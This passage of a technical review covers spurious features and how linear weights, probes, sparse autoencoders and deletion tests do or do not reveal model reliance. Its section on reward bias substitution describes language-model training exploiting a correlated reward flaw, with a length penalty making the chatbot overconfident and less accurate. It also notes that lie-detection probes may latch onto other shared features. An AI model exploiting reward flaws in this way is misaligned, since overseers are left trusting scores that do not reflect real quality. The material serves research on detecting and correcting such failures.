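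The average weight was therefore 4.36. The main network had nine inputs before the deletion and eight after it. If the logistic regression used the same nine inputs, capital gain accounted for 60% of the total weight and the other eight features had an average weight of 1.95.

These numbers depend on the scaling of the inputs, which the preprint doesn't state. Capital gains in the 32,561 training records have a standard deviation of about $7,385. If the inputs were already in standard deviations, a gain of that size would multiply the odds of a high income by exp(23.63), or 18 billion, which is hardly credible. Min-max scaling is more plausible. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, give the range of capital gain as $0 to $99,999, so the per-SD weight would be

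23.63 × 7,385/99,999 = 1.75.

Without a penalty, the same model could have any of these weights on capital gain:

| Unit of capital gain | Weight |
|---|---|
| One dollar | 0.00024 |
| One thousand dollars | 0.24 |
| One standard deviation | 1.75 |
| The whole range | 23.63 |

The second row isn't hypothetical, because *adult*, a copy of the dataset for the programming language R, gives capital gains in thousands of dollars.

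Capital gain has an unusually small standard deviation for its range, because it is zero in 91.7% of the training records (YData, 2024). Husbands make up 40.5% of the records, so a yes-or-no feature for "husband" has a standard deviation of 0.49. With min-max scaling, a weight of 3.6 on "husband" would give it the same per-SD weight as capital gain. By this measure, the model could therefore rely more on "husband" than on capital gain even if the weight on "husband" were well below the cut-off of 8.71.

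It's unclear whether the rule would delete capital gain if it used per-SD weights. If all the other weight were on yes-or-no features as common as "husband", the cut-off would be about 2.1 and the rule would keep capital gain. If that weight were all on features with as much spread as years of education, the cut-off would be about 1.0 and the rule would delete capital gain.

The top of the range may not be a real amount either. In the IPUMS CPS documentation for the survey's variable, *CAPGAIN*, 99,999 is a code for people to whom the item doesn't apply, and 99,997 is a code for the highest amounts. If Adult's 99,999 is also a code, the min-max weight partly depends on which number was chosen as the code.

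### Is capital gain a shortcut?

Rodriguez-Alvarez calls capital gain both a spurious shortcut and a data leak. Which it is depends on where the label came from. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000) describes a closely related dataset whose label came from total personal income. It reports that Adult's label came instead from adjusted gross income, an amount used to calculate tax. Adjusted gross income includes capital gains and total personal income doesn't, according to IPUMS's *Disposition of INCCAPG in previous years*, a forum reply from a project that distributes census data.

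So in Adult, capital gain is part of the income that determines the label. A person with a gain of $60,000 will nearly always have an adjusted gross income above $50,000, whatever their education or working hours. There can be exceptions because the calculation subtracts items such as alimony and some pension contributions. This all depends on UCI's account being right. Ding and colleagues reconstructed Adult by matching 13 of its 15 columns exactly to survey records, but they don't name the income variable. UCI's page for Adult itself, *Census Income* (1996), at least shows that whoever extracted the data had access to adjusted gross income, because they kept only people for whom it exceeded $100.

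The Census Bureau calculates both numbers with a model that simulates tax returns, as IPUMS CPS explains, rather than asking survey respondents for them. The feature and the label therefore share a source as well as a definition.

Capital gain is therefore a partial leak if the aim is to predict income from someone's job and background, but a legitimate input if the aim is to estimate taxable income from financial records. It is not spurious in either case, in the usual sense of a correlation that might not hold in use. Capital gains are part of the income used to define the label, so their link to it is more dependable than education's. In the related dataset, where the label excludes capital gains, the column with the same name is only a proxy, since people with investments tend to have higher incomes.

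Rodriguez-Alvarez contrasts capital gain with "merit" features such as education and hours worked. But the label measures taxable income, not merit, so a model that ignores capital gains does worse at the stated task of predicting income. Someone who wants to predict earnings from work should change the label as well as the features.

### Accuracy after the deletion

After deleting capital gain, Rodriguez-Alvarez trained networks of different sizes on the other eight features. Accuracy recovered to about 82.7% once a network had at least 16 hidden units. Rodriguez-Alvarez describes this as a phase transition, because without the easy feature the network needs more capacity to learn how education, age and hours combine.

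An accuracy of 82.7% is less impressive than it looks, because 76% of the people in Adult have low incomes, according to the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*. The same page gives an error rate of 19.5%, or an accuracy of 80.5%, for 1R, which uses a single feature. Ding and colleagues report 85% for an ordinary logistic regression on Adult. Their model probably had more features than Rodriguez-Alvarez's networks, but its result shows that high accuracy on Adult doesn't require hidden units when capital gain is available.

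Another result from Ding and colleagues suggests that hidden units may not matter much without capital gain either. They built a newer dataset, ACSIncome, from 1.66 million survey records. It applies the same $50,000 threshold to total personal income, and its ten features don't include capital gain. Predicting the more common label for everyone is right 63.1% of the time, logistic regression 77.1%, and boosted decision trees, which can learn complicated combinations of features, 79.7%. The linear model therefore achieves 14.0 of the 16.6 percentage points that boosted trees gain over the baseline. ACSIncome comes from a different survey and year, so this doesn't refute the claim about Adult, but it makes a strong need for non-linearity less likely.

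The obvious check is to fit a logistic regression to the same eight inputs and compare it with the networks. Training each size of network several times would also help, because small networks sometimes get stuck during training, and a few such runs could be mistaken for a threshold at 16 units. The preprint reports no repeated runs.

The paper compares the rule with an L1 penalty, which removed education and working hours and left the model relying on "husband". Rodriguez-Alvarez attributes this to the fact that the penalty does not take ethics into account. Scaling may be a simpler explanation. A strong L1 penalty favours features with a large spread, and after min-max scaling "husband" has nearly three times the standard deviation of years of education and more than six times that of capital gain.

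### Flip rates

Rodriguez-Alvarez also tested how easily changes to a person's record could alter the predictions of two networks, each with 32 hidden units. The first change added a very large capital gain to the records of people with low incomes. It flipped 100% of the original network's predictions to high income, but 0% of those from the network trained after the deletion.

Deleting any feature, genuine or spurious, would have produced the 0%, because a network can't respond to an input it doesn't have. The 100% isn't clearly a fault. If the added gains were well above $50,000, these people's adjusted gross incomes would have exceeded the threshold too, and the original network's changed predictions would have been correct.

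The second change set a person's family relationship to "husband". This flipped 21.18% of the original network's predictions and 7.66% of the pruned network's. The lower rate was not guaranteed, since both networks had the "husband" input. This is the preprint's most interesting finding, and it is slightly surprising because deleting a feature often makes a model rely more on those that remain.

A lower flip rate doesn't necessarily mean less reliance. Suppose that changing a record to "husband" adds 2 to the log-odds in both networks. If the original network gives someone a 20% chance of a high income, the change raises it to 65% and the prediction flips. If the pruned network gives the same person 10%, the change raises it to only 45% and the prediction stays the same. To rule out this explanation, we would need the average change in log-odds as well as the flip rate, or a comparison in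 which both networks predict a high income equally often.

Two other controls would help. One is to train both networks from many random starting points and see how much the flip rates vary. The other is to delete a different feature, such as age, and retrain. If that also cut the "husband" flips by two thirds, the cause would be having one feature fewer rather than losing a shortcut.

It is also unclear whether the test measures gender bias, as assumed in the preprint. Changing an unmarried man to a husband changes his marital status, not his sex. The label may also be linked to marriage. According to IPUMS CPS's *UH_AGI_A1*, the survey's adjusted gross income is the value for the head of each tax-filing unit, which can be a married couple. If a husband's record contains the couple's joint income, being married makes a high-income label more likely even if he earns no more than a single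 man. Changing "husband" to "wife" would be a better test of gender bias, although the training data have only 1,568 wives to 13,193 husbands.

### Where the reliance goes after a deletion

When a deleted feature has near-copies, retraining can simply move the weight to them. Take the photographs of birds again, with the bird's shape (cue A, right 80% of the time), water in the background (cue B, 90%) and the caption that usually agrees with the background (cue C, 86%). Someone who deletes B and retrains gets

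log-odds = 1.39A + 1.82C.

The model now gives the caption more weight than the shape, as it did with the background. The table compares this model with two alternatives, on ordinary photographs and on new ones where the background matches the label only half the time.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary photographs | Accuracy, random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| All three cues | 90% | 50% |
| Delete B, then retrain | 86% | 50% |
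| Delete B and C, then retrain | 80% | 80% |
| Train on all three, then drop the term for B | 80% | 80% |

Deleting B alone loses four points on ordinary photographs and gains nothing on the new ones. Deleting both B and the caption works, but requires knowing that they carry the same information. Dropping B's term after training, as in the last row, gives the same result without that knowledge. The caption adds nothing while B is in the model, so it gets no weight, and only the shape is left when B's term is dropped. This depends on the model putting all the weight for the shared information on B. With an L2 penalty, for example, some of that weight would be on the caption and would remain after B's term was dropped.

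Adult contains near-copies of this kind. YData counts 14,976 people married to a civilian spouse, and 14,761 who are a husband or a wife. Marital status and sex together therefore identify husbands almost exactly, so deleting the "husband" column from a model that has both would change little.

The same problem affects attempts to remove race or gender from a model. Le Quy and colleagues note that postcodes, for example, can stand in for race, and warn that removing every feature correlated with such an attribute could make the data far less useful.

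### Reward bias substitution

The shift is harder to detect when a model's outputs change in response to a correction, as a chatbot's answers do during training. Lamparth and colleagues studied this in the May 2026 paper in which a penalty on long answers made a chatbot overconfident. They use the term *reward bias substitution* for cases where training stops exploiting one flaw in the reward and exploits a correlated one instead.

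They started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and a separate reward model that scores its answers. They trained the language model for 600 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. The reward for an answer was

reward = reward model's score − c × (number of tokens)/100,

where a token is a word or part of a word. They used c = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

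| Measure | No penalty (c = 0) | Strongest penalty (c = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for telling right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so someone who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Unlike the "husband" result, this one has a control. In the runs without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the changes, not the training itself. The explanation is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which takes words, and that reward models give higher scores to confident answers. But confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell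 by 15 points. Some of that fall could have a more direct cause, such as the model having less room to work out an answer.

Their theory explains why checks on the reward model alone can miss the problem. These checks measure the model's reliance on features such as length and confidence by the weights in the best linear approximation to its scores on a fixed set of answers. Subtracting length's term from the scores sets its weight to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the correction looks perfect on that set. But training then produces new answers, which the checks don't cover.

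In a simple case, the features are normally distributed with variance 1, and length and confidence both have a weight of 0.5. Training maximises the reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from where it started. If length and confidence have a correlation of ρ in the original model's answers, training raises average confidence by

(0.5 + 0.5ρ)/β,

and by 0.5/β if we first remove the length term. With β = 1:

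| Correlation ρ | Rise in confidence, full reward | Rise in confidence, length term removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If longer answers tend to be less confident, the reward for length was also lowering confidence, and removing it lets confidence rise. This effect depends on the correlation between length and confidence in the original model's answers. The fixed set may come from other models and have a different correlation.

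Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. The same reward model, correction and fixed set can lead to a real improvement, an improvement with a side effect, a substitution or an overcorrection, depending on the language model being trained. No score calculated on the fixed set can distinguish these outcomes, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. Comparing answers from models trained with and without the correction can distinguish them, if the comparison covers both quality and the other suspect features.

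They also retested two published corrections. One of them, by Huang and colleagues, adjusts scores for length after the reward model has been trained. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But this figure pools answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, all four of the most recent reward models now gave higher scores to *shorter* answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whichever direction that had run.

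Of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed, five reduced true quality in at least one setting (two of these in the reviewers' own retests). Twelve others improved quality after training or selection, but too little was reported about other features to rule out a side effect. The effect of the remaining 13 on quality wasn't measured.

A correlation between two biases doesn't guarantee that reliance will move from one to the other. Among 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could be expected to encourage sycophancy as a result, but sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment. This is a reason to measure several features after a correction, including some that nobody expects to change. Rodriguez-Alvarez measured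 one, "husband", and the other seven could have changed in either direction.

### When to delete a feature

The clearest case for deletion is a feature that leaks the label and won't be available when someone needs the prediction. It should be removed whatever its weight. A fall in test accuracy is not a reason to keep it, because the model could not have achieved the earlier accuracy in practice. A cut-off on weights is unsuitable here because it would keep a leaking feature with a small weight.

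Deletion also makes sense when people know that a feature is outside the task and can remove its near-copies too. The newsgroup developers did this by stripping whole headers. If they had deleted only the words above a cut-off, the classifier could have learned to use other words from the same header.

Automatic deletion does the most damage when the largest weight belongs to a genuine feature. If cue B were the bird's shape and cue A the background, deleting B would leave a model that uses only the background. It would be right on 80% of ordinary photographs. On photographs with random backgrounds, it would be right 50% of the time, compared with 90% for the original model. Wang and Culotta's annotators judged more than half of the heavily weighted words to be genuine, so this risk is not rare.

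Deleting a suppressor loses accuracy too, which is worth accepting only if the noise is likely to behave differently in use.

Some features should be given a different weight, not removed. If the researchers had deleted asthma from the pneumonia model, the model would have given patients with asthma the same risk as similar patients without it. Correcting the weight by hand keeps information that deleting the feature would lose.

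## What do linear weights say about a neural network?

A neural network has no single weight for each input feature, so people fit a linear model to the network's training data or internal activations and read that model's weights instead. How much these weights reveal about the network depends on whether the linear model was fit to the data or to the activations.

### A linear model fitted to the same data

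Rodriguez-Alvarez uses a logistic regression as a stand-in for a network that nobody has trained yet, and takes its large weight on capital gain as confirmation that standard models rely heavily on that feature. This assumes a network would learn the same thing from the data as the linear model did.

In the example from LaBonte and Muthukumar, where a linear model can use only the shortcut, that can be true early in training and false later. If the shortcut is wrong in a fraction ε of examples, its weight in the logistic regression is ln((1 − ε)/ε). In a simplified version of their network with one neuron, the response to the shortcut first settles at exactly this value. The genuine rule then grows at a rate proportional to

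2ε(1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε),

and eventually overtakes the shortcut. The rate is about four times as high for ε = 0.1 as for ε = 0.01. In simulations of the full network, when the shortcut was wrong often enough, some neurons learned the genuine rule while others kept the shortcut, and the network came to classify even the examples where the shortcut was wrong. The logistic regression's weights would be the same throughout.

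A linear model can also make a network look better than it is. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated data with a genuine feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut. They spread both features over 100 inputs and multiplied the shortcut's values by a constant to make it more *available*, or easier to extract. Suppose the shortcut matches the label 85% of the time and correlates at 0.6 with the genuine feature within each class. By the formula for two overlapping classes, the best linear rule has a weight of 2.06 on the genuine feature and 0.84 on the shortcut, when each feature is measured in units of its standard deviation within a class.

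Linear models stayed fairly close to the best rule. But a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, was enough to make a network rely too much on the shortcut, and adding layers made this worse. If the shortcut was available enough, networks could rely on it more than on the genuine feature. Similarly, on images of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label, the image classifier ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable guide.

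Real shortcuts can be very available. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports that colour accounted for 25% of the variance of the raw data in a set of coloured digits. A penalty or separable data can give linear models the same bias towards available features, but the classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlap.

### Feature strength

A linear model might be a better stand-in for a neural network if it used the network's activations instead of the raw inputs. Researchers tested this by training two kinds of classifier on the same ambiguous texts. For example, if every training text is either Spanish code or English prose, a classifier can succeed by recognising the language or by recognising code. Testing it on Spanish prose and English code shows which it learned.

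The *feature difference* is the average log-odds on these two new combinations in favour of the answer that follows the language over the one that follows code. The researchers found that they could give each feature F a single number, its strength s, such that

feature difference between F and G ≈ s(F) − s(G).

These strengths work like chess ratings. If language has a strength of 8 and code has 3, a classifier trained on that pair should favour language by about 5.

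They calculated strengths for 37 text features, in 663 pairs, using the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. One kind of classifier was a linear probe on the unchanged network's activations, averaged over the text. The other was the network itself after fine-tuning, which adjusts all its parameters. Strengths fitted to the other pairs predicted the winner of a left-out pair 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuning. But the two sets of strengths were only weakly correlated. Across pairs, the correlation between the feature differences was 0.52.

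Some geometry explains why probes behave so regularly. Suppose language shifts the activations by +u or −u, and code shifts them by +v or −v, where u and v are lists of numbers. The two training classes are then centred on u + v and −(u + v), and a simple probe scores each text by its position along u + v. For a text with the first class's language and the second class's code value, the score is

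(u − v)·(u + v) = |u|² − |v|²,

so the probe follows whichever feature shifts the activations further. Fine-tuning can change the activations, so the original shifts don't settle which feature wins. The researchers also tried naming the intended feature in the prompt. This usually moved the fine-tuned classifier towards that feature, but barely affected the probe.

Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features for both kinds of classifier. A probe meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn another feature that its training examples share, and a classifier fine-tuned on the same examples might learn yet another.

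### Rotating the activations

Unlike the newsgroup classifier, which had weights on words, a probe has weights on activations. Activations have no names, and in many networks the individual activations are partly arbitrary.

Let h be the list of activations at some layer, and suppose the next layer multiplies it by a matrix M. Now rotate the activations, replacing h with Rh, where R is a rotation matrix, and replace M with MRᵀ. Since RᵀR is the identity matrix,

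(MRᵀ)(Rh) = Mh,

so the next layer receives the same values as before and the network makes the same predictions. A probe with weights w does too, if we rotate its weights as well, because (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h.

Suppose a probe on two activations has weights of 2 and 0. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees changes the weights to 1.41 and 1.41. A cut-off of 1.5 would flag the first activation before the rotation and neither activation after it. Retraining with an L2 penalty would give the same rotated weights, since the sum of squares is 4 in both cases. The L1 penalty would rise from 2 to 2.83, so rotating the activations could change the predictions of a probe trained with an L1 penalty.

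This argument applies where the network only multiplies the activations by matrices, as it mostly does in the main stream of activations through a language model. A ReLU acts on each activation separately, so its individual outputs have a special role, even though they can be rotated and the rotation then undone. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) consider it unlikely that single activations in language models are special.

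The probe's direction is more meaningful than its separate weights, because if we rotate the activations, the direction rotates with them. We can measure how much the activations vary along this direction, or how the output changes when we move them along it.

### Information that the network doesn't use

A probe can read a feature from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that feature. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) shows this with a network trained to classify pictures of clothes in ten random colours. The colours don't help with the task, but a probe could still read them from the activations.

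An accurate probe may also have learned part of the task itself instead of reading the property from the network. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* to check this. In a typical control task, the probe has to learn a random label for each word. If it does nearly as well on this as on a real property, such as the part of speech, much of its accuracy may come from memorising words. But passing this check doesn't show that the network uses the property. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites later work by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that probes can be accurate for properties that a model doesn't need for its task.

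### Large weights on unused directions

An unused direction can even get the largest weight. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive this for probes that predict a number by minimising squared error. As in the model of superconductors, least squares divides each uncorrelated direction's covariance with the target by its variance, and an L2 penalty increases the divisor:

w = c/(V + λ/n),

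where c is the covariance in the sample, V is the variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of the penalty on the total loss. Even a direction unrelated to the target will have a small covariance by chance, typically √V/√n if the target has a variance of 1. Without a penalty, its weight is therefore about 1/√(nV), which is large when the direction hardly varies.

For example, take 8,000 examples and a penalty of 10,000. One direction has a real correlation of 0.2 with the target and another has only a chance covariance:

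| Direction | Standard deviation | Covariance | Weight without penalty | Weight with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the target | 2 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.076 |
| Unrelated | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.12 | 0.00009 |

Without the penalty, the unrelated direction has 11 times the weight of the related one. The unrelated direction differs from the suppressors in brain recordings, which get large weights because they help cancel noise.

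Emneby and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 4,096 activations per layer. They trained probes to predict people's birth years from the activations at their names. To test whether the network uses a probe's direction, they took a prompt about, for example, somebody born in the 1920s and replaced the activations' component along that direction with its value for somebody born in the 1980s. If the network uses the direction, the decade it predicts should move towards the 1980s.

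The average squared error relative to the new decade was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe, the same as with no change, and 7.1 with the best penalised probe. A method that searches directly for the direction with the greatest effect on the output reduced the error to 6.4, and its direction was 26 degrees from the penalised probe's but 85 degrees from the unpenalised one's. The penalised probe gave little weight to a direction with about 6,700 times the variance of its own, so its direction wasn't simply the one that varied most.

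Testing the probe on new examples may not reveal the problem. It did for Llama, where the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on others. But in a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, the unpenalised probe was about ten times as accurate as the penalised one on new sequences, yet moving the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the output. When the researchers fitted the unpenalised probe to every possible short sequence, one direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. They don't know why this direction was related to the target.

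These results cover only one large model, and they are for number-predicting probes rather than logistic ones. They also complicate the case for whitening. Whitening removes the L2 penalty's bias toward high-variance directions, and here that bias helped find a direction that the network used. The penalty's strength also mattered, and the researchers chose it by its effect on the output rather than by the probe's accuracy.

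### Deleting what the probe found

Another way to find out whether a network uses some information is to delete it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, traces this to *amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. It removes the part of the activations that lies along a probe's direction and measures the change in the network's behaviour. If ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

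h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.

Elazar and colleagues repeated the deletion with a new probe each time, but many later researchers delete only one direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this usually leaves the information in place. Suppose a network stores the same value y in two activations, so h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first. Deleting the probe's direction gives (0, y), and a new probe can still recover y from the second activation. If the network also uses only the first activation, its accuracy collapses even though y is still available. If it uses only the second, its accuracy doesn't change, even though it depends entirely on y.

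Jiang found the same problem in small networks trained to track a running state, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe nearly always recovered the old accuracy, in one case going from 98.7% to 98.8%. Jiang then deleted up to 100 directions, fitting a new probe after each, and found that the networks did need the information. On two of the three tasks, deleting a single direction had removed at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy above chance. Deleting many removed between 78% and 98% of it in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while deleting as many random directions removed at most 3.9%.

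The longer procedure isn't always conclusive. In many of these networks, new probes still did better than chance after 100 deletions. In one training run, deleting 23 directions left a new probe with 51.4% accuracy, barely better than guessing, yet the network solved the task as well as before. This network may have been using information stored in a non-linear form, which a linear probe can't detect.

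Jiang's result also casts doubt on some conclusions drawn from deleting one direction. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) deleted the direction that a probe used to recognise memorised texts in a small language model. The probe's signal at that layer fell by three quarters, but the model still recited the texts. The paper concludes that the probe's direction is separate from whatever produces the recitation. The recitation may not depend on that direction, but it could still depend on the same information stored along other directions. The signal partly recovered within two layers, so some of the information evidently survived.

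Deleting more directions doesn't always isolate the feature either. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that process images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Probes read the relevant information almost perfectly from every layer of both. Intervening on one direction had the expected effect in Chameleon, but intervening on one or several directions had no selective effect in BAGEL. The paper attributes this to the information being entangled with BAGEL's general abilities. If so, a large drop in performance after such a deletion would be weak evidence about the particular feature.

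### The final layer

The weights of an image classifier's final layer are part of the network, and the log-odds are a weighted sum of the activations just before them, so these weights don't have the main weakness of a probe. But there can be thousands of these activations, most with a non-zero weight, and they don't come with labels for what they represent.

As a remedy, Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021) refitted the final layer with an elastic net, so that each class depended on only a few activations. They worked out what each activation represented from images that strongly excited it. Someone looking for shortcuts can then check a short list of activations, as the newsgroup developers did with words. However, the weights describe the refitted classifier, which may use only one of several similar activations that the original network used together.

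Final-layer weights also may not reflect how much information the earlier layers contain about a feature. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* measures this information for the genuine features by retraining only the final layer on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. A network may represent a bird's shape well but give it little weight because the background was more useful in training. In that case, retraining the final layer can fix the reliance on the background without changing the earlier layers.

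In other cases the problem is in the earlier layers. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers that shared some of their layers. They trained one network's unshared layers on ordinary images and the other's on images with a shortcut, such as a watermark that matched the label. By varying which layers were shared, they measured how much each part of the network contributed to the extra errors on images without the shortcut.

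No single block of layers explained all of the damage. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and the later ones by losing information about the genuine features. The final layer's weights can't show a genuine feature that an earlier layer has discarded. The pattern also varied between datasets and types of network, so a method that works on one network's final layer may not work on another's.

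### Latents and the full stop

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) attempt to provide the missing names. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite activations as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction, and zᵢ is the activity of latent i. Only a few latents are active at a time. To name one, researchers usually collect texts that activate it and ask a language model what they have in common.

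Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether latents make better inputs for probes than ordinary activations on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly using the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they chose the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. On average, these probes did no better than probes trained on ordinary activations, even with few examples or noisy labels.

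The named latents did help reveal a shortcut in one task, distinguishing text written by people from text written by ChatGPT. A single latent had an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A detector trained on this data could therefore do fairly well without learning anything about how AI writes.

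The researchers made the same discovery with an ordinary probe. They ran a logistic regression on Gemma's activations for 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and most of the tokens with the highest outputs were punctuation. This method avoids the problem of rotation because it uses the probe's output rather than its individual weights.

Kantamneni and colleagues still see two advantages for SAEs. Many latents already have descriptions online, so checking one is quick. SAEs may also reveal more than one shortcut. An ordinary probe combines everything it learns into one output, so its highest values may reveal only the most important feature. Latents can separate several features, which could expose a shortcut that ranks second or third in importance.

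The automatic descriptions of latents are not always right. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who trusted that description would have deleted a genuine feature. In another task, recognising headlines from Barack Obama's presidency, the best latent had an AUC of 0.782 and a description about strings of numbers. That latent could be a shortcut, but the Italian example is a reason to look at the texts before deciding.

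Deleting latents that looked spurious helped only slightly. The researchers took three tasks on which SAE probes did badly when the test data differed from the training data. They asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance, then compared a probe on all eight with a probe on only the top one. Using only the top latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. On the third, the AUC changed by 0.077, apparently for the worse, since the researchers conclude that this task needs all eight latents.

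Most of the loss had another cause. The best latent for recognising the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 on the same texts translated into French. Any reader of the latent's description would have kept it because it was about the right subject, but it wasn't active at all on the French phrase.

### Muting latents inside a classifier

The punctuation latent shows a fault in the data and in any detector trained on that data. It doesn't show that Gemma itself relies on punctuation, because Gemma's output doesn't depend on the added probe.

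In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a conference paper from April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues use latents in a way that does test the network. They train an SAE on the activations just before an image classifier's final layer. They label a few images by whether the shortcut is present, find the 1% of latents most correlated with it, and set those latents to zero. The SAE turns the remaining latents back into activations, which go to the unchanged final layer.

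One of their tasks was to tell malignant skin tumours from benign ones. Half of the benign training images contained coloured bandages, compared with 0.5% of the malignant ones, so a network could learn that a bandage means the tumour is harmless. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four groups, using 25 labelled images from each group to choose the latents:

| Network and task | Original | Latents muted |
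|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, skin tumours | 33.5% | 74.9% |
| AlexNet, skin tumours | 38.6% | 52.8% |
| ResNet50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 41.2% |

For ResNet50 on skin tumours, it worked nearly as well when the researchers labelled only benign images. With AlexNet, retraining the final layer on 200 labelled images per group worked better than muting on both tasks.

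Accuracy stayed high until the researchers had muted more than 70% of the latents. They take this as a sign that the SAE reliably separates the shortcut from the genuine features. It could also mean that most latents have little effect on the output. Muting random latents, or passing the activations through the SAE without muting any, would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports neither comparison.

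Ahsan and colleagues chose latents by correlation, not by weight. But a final layer does imply a weight for each latent. If it computes w·h, substituting the SAE's approximation gives

w·h ≈ w·b + z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + …,

so the network's weight on latent i is w·dᵢ. Rotating the activations leaves this number unchanged, because w and dᵢ rotate together. A latent that correlates strongly with bandages but has a weight near zero hardly affects the result, and muting it would achieve nothing. As with other features, per-SD weights allow a fairer comparison. The sum also leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, which could include part of the shortcut.

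### When a weight is evidence about the network

A large weight is evidence that a network relies on a shortcut only if someone can name the feature, the feature lies on the network's path from input to output, and changing it changes the output. A logistic regression on the raw inputs can meet the first two conditions, since its features are also the network's inputs. But its weights belong to a different model, so testing the third condition requires changing the input and rerunning the network. A probe can be perfectly accurate and still find a direction that fails the second condition. In the skin classifier, the latents had a known relation to bandages, the final layer received its input from them, and muting them changed the diagnoses. Recognising this as a shortcut still required knowing that a bandage is not evidence that a tumour is benign.

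## Which further tests confirm or clear a flagged feature?

Muting the bandage latents changed the skin classifier's diagnoses, which is direct evidence that it relied on bandages. Most other tests are less direct, and each covers only part of what people mean by a spurious feature. Some check whether the model relies on the feature, and others check whether the feature is associated with the label. Very few check whether that association is outside the intended task.

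### Refitting on resampled data

The simplest test is to refit the model on many random samples of the training data and see how much the weight varies. This tests whether the feature is associated with the label, because a weight that keeps changing sign may well be due to chance. For example, the word that appears in 20 of 2,000 texts, 19 of them positive, has a weight of about 3.0. A random sample of 2,000 texts, drawn with replacement, has a 37% chance of missing the one negative text that contains the word, which makes the best-fitting weight infinite.

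Resampling doesn't test reliance. The model in use adds 3.0 to the log-odds whenever the word appears, whatever weight another sample would have produced.

With an L1 penalty, some refits can select a feature while others select a near-copy of it, as Faletto and Bien showed, so a low selection count doesn't clear a feature that has near-copies.

A stable weight isn't evidence against a shortcut either. "Keith" would probably get a large weight in nearly every sample of the newsgroup posts.

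### Permuting a feature or retraining without it

A permutation test shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much the unchanged model's loss rises. A retraining test fits a new model without the feature and measures how much higher its loss is than the original model's.

For a linear regression with squared error, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) derives the effect of permutation. Shuffling replaces each value with an unrelated one, and the difference between two unrelated values has twice the feature's variance, Vⱼ. The loss therefore rises by

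2wⱼ²Vⱼ,

which is twice the square of the per-SD weight. Correlations with other features make no difference.

They matter a great deal for retraining, as Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, showed in October 2025. In their set-up, each feature is one independent variable plus Δ times each of the others, so all the features are equally correlated. The square root of the rise in loss after retraining is

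wⱼ(1 − Δ)√(1 + c),

where c is the fraction of the removed weight that each remaining feature takes over. At Δ = 0 the others take over nothing. As Δ approaches 1, they replace the missing feature completely and the loss hardly rises.

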